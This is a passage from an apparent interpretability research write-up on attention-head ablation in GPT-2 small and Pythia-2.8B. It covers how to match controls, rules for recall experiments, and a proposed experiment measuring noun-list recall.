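where $\ell_v$ is the logit of token $v$ and $y$ is the right token. If $\ell_y$ fell by 3.0 and $\log p_y$ by 0.05, the last term must have fallen by about 2.95. Almost all of the change was therefore a shift that the right token shared with its competitors, which leaves the probabilities as they were. Xu interprets the gap as a sign that later layers rebuild the lost contribution, but a shared shift is enough to explain it. Accuracy did fall, from 27.9% to 21.1%, so the heads weren't irrelevant.

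Matching controls by layer can also become impossible. In Pythia-2.8B, the group that Wang tested has 443 of the model's 1,024 heads, including more than half of the heads in 17 layers. A control with the same number of heads in each layer had to include 222 heads from the group. Removing this control eliminated 90.5% of the gain, compared with 97.1% for the group, but because the two overlap so much, the comparison can't show whether the choice of heads mattered. Removing random sets of 443 heads from outside the group eliminated only 2.9%. This is strong evidence that the heads needed for copying are mostly inside the group, although these controls differ from it in depth, and any two of them share at least 305 heads. Even so, identifying a group with 43% of the model's heads does little to locate the memory.

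These cases suggest the following rules for recall experiments:

- The intact model should be good at the task.
- Each control set should have as many heads in each layer as the chosen set, and share none with it.
- Controls should do about as much damage to ordinary text. Matching them by damage to recall would remove the very difference that the experiment is supposed to measure.
- There should be at least 19 control sets, and preferably hundreds. With five, even a chosen set that is no different from the rest has a 1 in 6 chance of doing the most damage.
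- The results should include the size of the damage, and the worst control as well as the average. In GPT-2 small, one random set destroyed 36.1% of the gain, while the 24 chosen heads destroyed 13.5%.

To find such controls, Gong and colleagues drew 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change in the model's output. They matched the sets on one group of prompts and tested them on another. GPT-2 small has 22,275 other sets with the same number of heads in each layer as Wang's five induction heads, so there are plenty of candidate controls for those heads too.

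### The experiment proposed in 2022

No published study appears to have run the head ablations that Armeni and colleagues proposed on their original stories. GPT-2 small is small enough for a thorough version:

1. Divide the 23 noun lists into 12 for choosing heads and 11 for testing them. All ten rotations of a list have to stay together, or the same nouns will appear in both halves. The new nouns for the control lists should also come from the same half.
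2. Prepare four kinds of second list: the same nouns in order, the same nouns in a new order, new nouns, and nonsense strings that repeat a nonsense first list.
3. Ablate each of the 144 heads and each of the 10,296 pairs. Use both an average output and the output from the same story with a different first list.
4. Record the surprisal of both lists in bits, noun by noun, and the loss on ordinary text.
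5. Build larger sets from the most damaging heads and pairs, each time adding the head that does the most further damage.
6. Fix these sets, then test them on the other 11 lists against matched controls.

With 120 stories and four kinds of list, testing the single heads and pairs takes about 5 million short runs for each type of replacement, probably a matter of hours on one modern graphics card. The second half of the lists is essential because about 500 of the 10,296 pairs would pass a 5% significance test by chance.

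A simple measure of recall is the surprisal of new nouns minus that of repeated nouns, both in the second list. Let $D(A)$ be how much of this benefit the model loses without head $A$. For a pair, the interaction is

$$D(A, B) - D(A) - D(B)$$

A clearly positive value suggests that the heads can replace each other. A negative value suggests that they work in sequence, because removing the second head does little once the first is gone. But a negative value can also appear because there is no more recall left to lose, so the pairs also need to be tested with partial damage, for instance by halving each head's output.

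The sufficiency test then restores only the chosen heads' outputs in a story with an unrelated first list. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses two controls that would work well here. One restores the same number of heads from outside the chosen set. The other restores the chosen heads' outputs from a text with the same structure but different tokens. If the chosen heads' outputs from a story that repeats a different list also bring back "muscle", the heads are supplying a general signal, perhaps that a list is repeating, rather than the word itself.

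The main accounts of recall predict different results:

| Account | Removing one head | Removing several heads | Restoring only the chosen heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | A few heads each do serious damage | A small set removes nearly all the benefit, and matched controls remove little | Most of the recall returns |
| Distributed | Every head does a little damage | Damage grows steadily with the number of heads, and controls do nearly as much | Recall returns gradually as more heads are restored |
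| Redundant | Little or no damage | Some sets do far more damage than their members do separately | One member of the set can bring most of the recall back |

A local account can include more than one step, so some of the few necessary heads may not improve recall when restored alone. Redundancy among three or more heads is easy to miss because removing any two of them may not reduce recall. Restoring heads one at a time, starting from the story with the unrelated list, would help find such groups.

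The answer may differ between the two halves of the process, supplying the marks and copying. Wang's results on random tokens suggest that, in GPT-2 small, a few heads do much of the copying while many can supply the marks. Noun lists might involve more heads because of the commas. Running every list once with commas and once without would show which heads are needed only when commas are present.
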